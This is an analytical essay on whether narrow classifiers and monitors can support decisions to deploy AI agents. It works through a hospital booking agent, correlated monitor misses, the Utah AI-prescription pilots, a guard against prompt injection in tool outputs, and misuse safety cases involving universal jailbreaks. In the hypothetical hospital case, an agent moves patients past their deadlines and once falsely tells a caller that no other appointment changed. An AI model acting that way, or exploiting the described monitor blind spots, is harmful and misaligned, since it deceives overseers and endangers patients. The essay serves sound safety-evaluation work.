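| 99% refusal rate | The model declines openly harmful prompts like those in the test | How it handles ordinary requests with booking tools | Matched pairs on a copy of the booking system, changing only another patient's deadline |
| Text filter with 2% misses | Few messages like the vendor's harmful examples will get through | Whether harmful bookings come with harmful messages | Run the filter on the messages from the harmful runs in those pairs |
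| Silent deception probe | Little, because the agent may have been honest or the probe may have missed its lies | Whether the probe works on this agent, and how often honest mistakes do harm | Instruct the agent to give 20 false confirmations and see how many the probe flags |

The last test can only count against the probe. If the probe misses most of the instructed lies, its failure to flag a statement is very little evidence that the statement is honest. Even if it catches them, the hospital still won't know whether it would catch lies that nobody requested.

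The hospital should set its pass mark before it sees any results. Reynolds recommends three possible verdicts. In the law-firm example, the firm accepts defects in up to 3% of memos and calculates one-sided 95% bounds on the defect rate. With 1 defect in 200 memos, the upper bound is 2.35%, so the evidence *supports* the claim. With 2 in 200, the upper bound is 3.11%, so the claim is *unresolved*. With 18 in 200, the lower bound is 5.90%, so the evidence *defeats* the claim.

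By the same standard, the hospital would need about 3,000 representative runs with no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Disproving the claim may take far fewer runs, so it makes sense to start with a test that could disprove it.

The hospital searches its logs for 30 requests that the agent can satisfy only by moving another patient. For each request, it writes a harmless version, in which the other patient can safely wait for the new date, and a harmful version, in which the new date falls after that patient's deadline. The agent should decline the harmful requests or ask a member of staff. It moves the other patient in 28 of the 30 harmless versions and in 9 of the 30 harmful ones.

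The agent takes some account of deadlines, but it ignores too many. In the nine harmful runs, it never refuses, and its messages are courteous enough to pass the filter. The probe flags one run, in which the agent told the caller that nobody else's appointment had changed. In the other eight, none of the vendor's three measures would have shown a problem.

These were deliberately difficult requests, so the 30% failure rate doesn't apply to the hospital's traffic as a whole. The lower bound on that rate is about 17%. The logs also show that staff could satisfy 1 request in 50 only by making another patient miss a deadline. If the test cases resemble those requests, the agent will do harm in at least

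0.17 × 0.02 = 0.0034,

or about 3.4 of every 1,000 requests. That is more than three times the limit, which defeats the claim after 60 runs. The hospital can skip the probe test, because no result from it would now justify letting the agent act alone on every request.

The hospital may still want the agent to fill empty slots without approval, since those bookings move nobody. Reynolds warns against revising a claim after a test to fit the cases that passed. If the hospital wrote down this narrower option before the test, it can consider the option now, but the 60 runs provide no evidence for it because every run involved moving another patient. The hospital would have to test the agent on requests for empty slots.

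## How can the gap be closed, and when is a narrow classifier enough?

The hospital's audit found that an agent had moved patients past their deadlines and that three measures had mostly failed to detect this. The hospital can respond in four ways, as can anyone else whose classifier is too narrow for the decision it informs.

| Remedy | What the hospital could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what matters | Compare every booking change with the deadlines of the patients it affects | Someone has to record the deadlines, and many other harms appear too late to stop |
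| Supply the missing fact | Show the monitor the other patient's deadline along with the message | The monitor handles more private data and more text in which an attacker can hide instructions |
| Add a second measure | Run another monitor on the booking changes themselves | More false alarms, and more work for whoever reviews them |
| Narrow the decision | Let the agent fill empty slots but not move anyone | Staff keep doing the rest |

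Comparing bookings with deadlines is the best choice where the records exist, because it doesn't require a classifier. But if doctors mention one deadline in five only in a letter, the check can't protect those patients. Other harms come to light too late for a direct check. The drug company, for example, might not learn that a leaked record had hurt someone until years after the export.

Permission checkers for coding agents missed far fewer unauthorised actions once researchers supplied a missing fact by writing the limits into each request. In ordinary use, someone has to write those limits and keep them up to date.

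### Two layers that each miss 10%

Suppose the hospital runs two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful bookings. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of the harmful bookings that got past the first, so only 1% get past both.

But suppose that 80 of every 1,000 harmful bookings come with an ordinary message that neither monitor can recognise as harmful. Each monitor misses those 80 and another 20 of the remaining 920, so each still misses 10% when tested alone. Together they miss the 80 and, on average, less than one other (20 × 20/920 = 0.4). About 8% get through, eight times as many as with independent misses. A third monitor of the same kind would also miss those 80.

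If m is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m), which is 0.01 + 0.09ρ when m is 10%.

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share, to 1.9%. Buying the second monitor from a different vendor may not help, since two text filters would both pass the courteous messages from the harmful runs. A monitor that reads the booking changes is more likely to fail on different cases.

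Attackers make it less likely that layers fail independently, because they look for inputs that defeat every layer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines refusal training, classifiers on requests and replies, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks and daily repairs. A *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a full answer to any question, would defeat the refusal training and both classifiers at once. The bans would then do little, because they depend on the system noticing suspicious requests. They do slow the search for such a jailbreak, since attackers can lose an account when an attempt fails.

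A second layer also adds false alarms. If either monitor can block a booking and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the hospital will block up to 2% of its harmless bookings. The hospital could instead block only when both monitors agree, but then a miss by either one lets a harmful booking through. The combined miss rate rises to 19% if the misses are independent.

### Releasing in stages

Utah is testing a narrowed decision in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI could issue first prescriptions for acne in the state without an office visit. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the year-long pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. The AI must choose from preapproved treatments, using images of the face and structured clinical data.

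Physicians approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review every case after the prescription is made, and from then on they check only a sample. Accounts of the sampling differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly checks, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

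These numbers alone would be weak evidence of safety. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%, and with 500 patients it is still 0.6%. Such bounds would be alarming for a powerful oral drug but are easier to accept for a cream that rarely does serious harm and that a patient can stop using. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has it also makes sense only if a mistake does little damage before the review. Much of the patients' safety therefore comes from the restriction to low-risk treatments.

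Sampling is slow to find rare mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain an error that the patient wouldn't notice. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of the five.

Agreement with physicians is itself a narrow measure, because it doesn't show whether anyone's skin improved. Nolla's target for agreement may also be hard to reach. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended over the first five months, which would fall short of that target. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data.

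Staged release doesn't settle who should set the stages. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in April and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. A law professor told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about federal rules on medical devices and prescribing, which a state can't waive.

### Asking for a revision instead of blocking

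How useful a classifier is for a decision also depends on what can be done after it flags something. Suppose one of the drug company's agents is summarising trial reports, and one report contains a hidden instruction to email the data to a stranger. Blocking the task prevents the leak but loses the summary. A guard could instead tell the agent to ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard of this kind, built for a framework called TRIAD. The guard reads the agent's plan before each tool call. It can let the plan proceed, refuse the task, or return the plan with written advice. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

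The evaluation paired 51 legitimate tasks with 40 attackers' instructions. For instructions hidden in a tool's output, the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of legitimate tasks that agents completed. TS-Guard, an earlier guard, can only judge an action safe or unsafe.

| Agent | Attacks, no guard | Attacks, TS-Guard | Attacks, three-way guard | Tasks, no guard | Tasks, TS-Guard | Tasks, three-way guard |
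|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 99 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 62 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 60 | 4 | 8 | 58 | 31 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 13 | 81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 4 | 11 | 70 | 52 | 73 |

The Qwen agent completed almost no legitimate tasks without a guard, because the attacks diverted it, and almost none with TS-Guard. Its row therefore doesn't show how much blocking reduces task completion, but the other three rows do. For example, TS-Guard stopped most attacks on Kimi but also cut its completed tasks from 58% to 31%. The three-way guard raised every agent's completion rate above the unguarded level by steering the agent back to its task.

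The guard needed training to use the third choice well. Sun and colleagues also tested the model they had trained it from, with the same three choices. On average across the four agents and two kinds of attack, agents completed 26% of tasks with the untrained guard and 69% with the trained one. The untrained guard too often refused everything when only part of a plan was unsafe.

The trained guard was also more permissive. With GPT-5.1, it led to 20.5 more completed tasks per 100 than TS-Guard, but also 7.9 more successful attacks. By those figures, TS-Guard is the better choice if a successful attack is more than 2.6 times as bad as a lost task, as a leak of patient records surely is. For the Qwen agent, that threshold is about 34 times. Checks and revisions also slow the agent down. Every test case contained an attack, so these results don't measure how the guards would affect ordinary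 work.

### From test results to a claim about risk

None of these remedies establishes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can try to show this with a *safety case*, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies safety cases to AI misuse. A developer can argue that the risk is acceptable because the model lacks a dangerous ability, but once the model has that ability, the argument has to rest on safeguards.

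The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** A policy that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so with the model. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind.
2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous users out, and some keep the other safeguards working.
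3. **Gather evidence.** This can include attacks by a red team and tests on existing data. Outsiders should collect or assess some of it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked at release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient,** and let others criticise the reasoning.

Clymer and colleagues use these steps to produce a numerical estimate. In their hypothetical example, a developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm and wants to show that the added risk stays below a threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team then tries to get useful answers to them, and graders score each answer from 0 to 1 against what the unprotected model would have given. The developer records how long the red team needs, adding the delay that account bans would have caused instead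 of actually banning accounts.

The developer then estimates

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average chance depends on how long attackers persist and how far they get in that time. The figures below are invented and assume that the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs to make the same progress with the model.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
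|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 1.6% | 0.46% |

With 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the protected model adds

(0.0046 − 0.0014) × 100 × $10 million = $3.2 million a year.

The unprotected model would add $14.6 million. If the threshold is $5 million, the developer can release the model only with its safeguards. A classifier's miss rate affects this result only by changing how much effort an attacker needs. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests adds little protection if the attacker can automatically try 100 variations in a minute without being banned.

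The estimate can change suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so the developer keeps testing after release and commits to fixing or restricting the model within a month of a warning. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to use it. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes days. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem, and say the argument is also hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

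The main advantage of this method is that the developer has to state and defend its assumptions, including that the requests are representative, that the red team is at least as capable as real novices, and that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Some of these assumptions rest on little more than expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their own risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The evidence can also go out of date. In 2025, they argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to re-examine that argument now that models so often suspect they are being tested.

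AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse are robust, but not a full safety case. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including how often the safeguards block harmless prompts.

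### What the EU's code asks

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) observed that EU law would require evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models, but that no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. They proposed four standards, including internal validity (whether a test supports its conclusion under the test conditions) and external validity (whether the conclusion holds under other conditions).

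The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the part most relevant to validity. Signatories must use testing methods that bring out what a model can do and minimise deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. A test of chat refusals would not meet that last condition for a model that companies will run as an agent with tools.

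The Code does allow narrow measures, however. Signatories also run quick, often automated evaluations at set points in a model's life, and these don't have to meet the stricter rules. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment, but passing is not enough for release, because a full assessment has to take place before the model goes on the market in any case. The Code applies only to model developers, so it would not bind the hospital or the drug company.

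### The dispute over narrow classifiers

An advantage of a narrow question is that people can check the answer. Two reviewers can usually agree on whether a message contains patient data, but they may never agree on whether a model meant to deceive someone, and nobody yet has the labelled examples to settle it. If safety is not a single attribute, a company waiting for a classifier that measures it will never get one.

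Narrow classifiers also use little enough compute to run on every message, and without them, messages would rarely get careful human review. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, people stopped fewer than one in seven. A decision can also rest on several narrow measurements instead of one classifier that answers the whole question. In the safety case, Clymer and colleagues derive a broad claim from such measurements and an argument that connects them.

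Critics can accept all of this and still object to how the scores are reported. Decision-makers often see a label such as "safe" but not the test behind it. Nolla Health cites clinicians' agreement with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations as evidence of strong clinical performance, although agreement doesn't measure how patients fare. Yu and colleagues object that evaluators describe resistance to particular prompts as general safety. They recommend calling such a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability.

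The mistake can do harm even if the classifier works well. Suppose reviewers were catching half of the drug company's 100 harmful actions each month, and the company dismissed the reviewers because its new text filter catches 95% of harmful text. The filter stops only 29 of the 100 actions, so the number that get through rises from 50 to 71.

This is a good reason to distrust broad claims based on narrow tests, but not to discard the tests, because the company would then have less information. Whoever relies on a passing score should be responsible for finding out its limits, because they often aren't stated with the score.

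### When a narrow classifier is enough

A company can reasonably rely on a narrow classifier if all of these conditions hold:

- **The harm rarely occurs without the thing the classifier detects.** The company has checked this on a sample that it collected without the classifier's help.
- **The company can tolerate the misses.** It has estimated them at the base rate in its own traffic and counted the cases outside the classifier's coverage.
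- **The response suits the evidence.** A flag that is usually wrong can justify a rewrite or a second check, but not a police report.
- **The tested system is the one in use.** The company repeats the tests when the model, its tools or its users change, and watches for people who learn to evade the classifier.
- **The company claims no more than it measured.** "Few replies contain patient data" is a claim that a text filter can support.

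The drug company could meet these conditions by changing its agents' permissions and keeping its filter. Of the 100 harmful actions a month, 70 came from tool calls with clean replies. If the company removes the tools that made those calls possible and has staff handle exports, the remaining 30 harmful actions all involve harmful text, so the filter's coverage rises from 30% to 100%. The filter would miss 5% of those 30, or one to two a month, compared with about 71 missed before.

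The filter would still raise about 10,000 false alarms a month. The company could tolerate that if a flag only makes the agent rewrite its reply, but not if each one needs an hour of a lawyer's time. If the company later lets the agents send email, it will have to estimate the coverage again, because an agent could then attach a patient's file to a harmless message.
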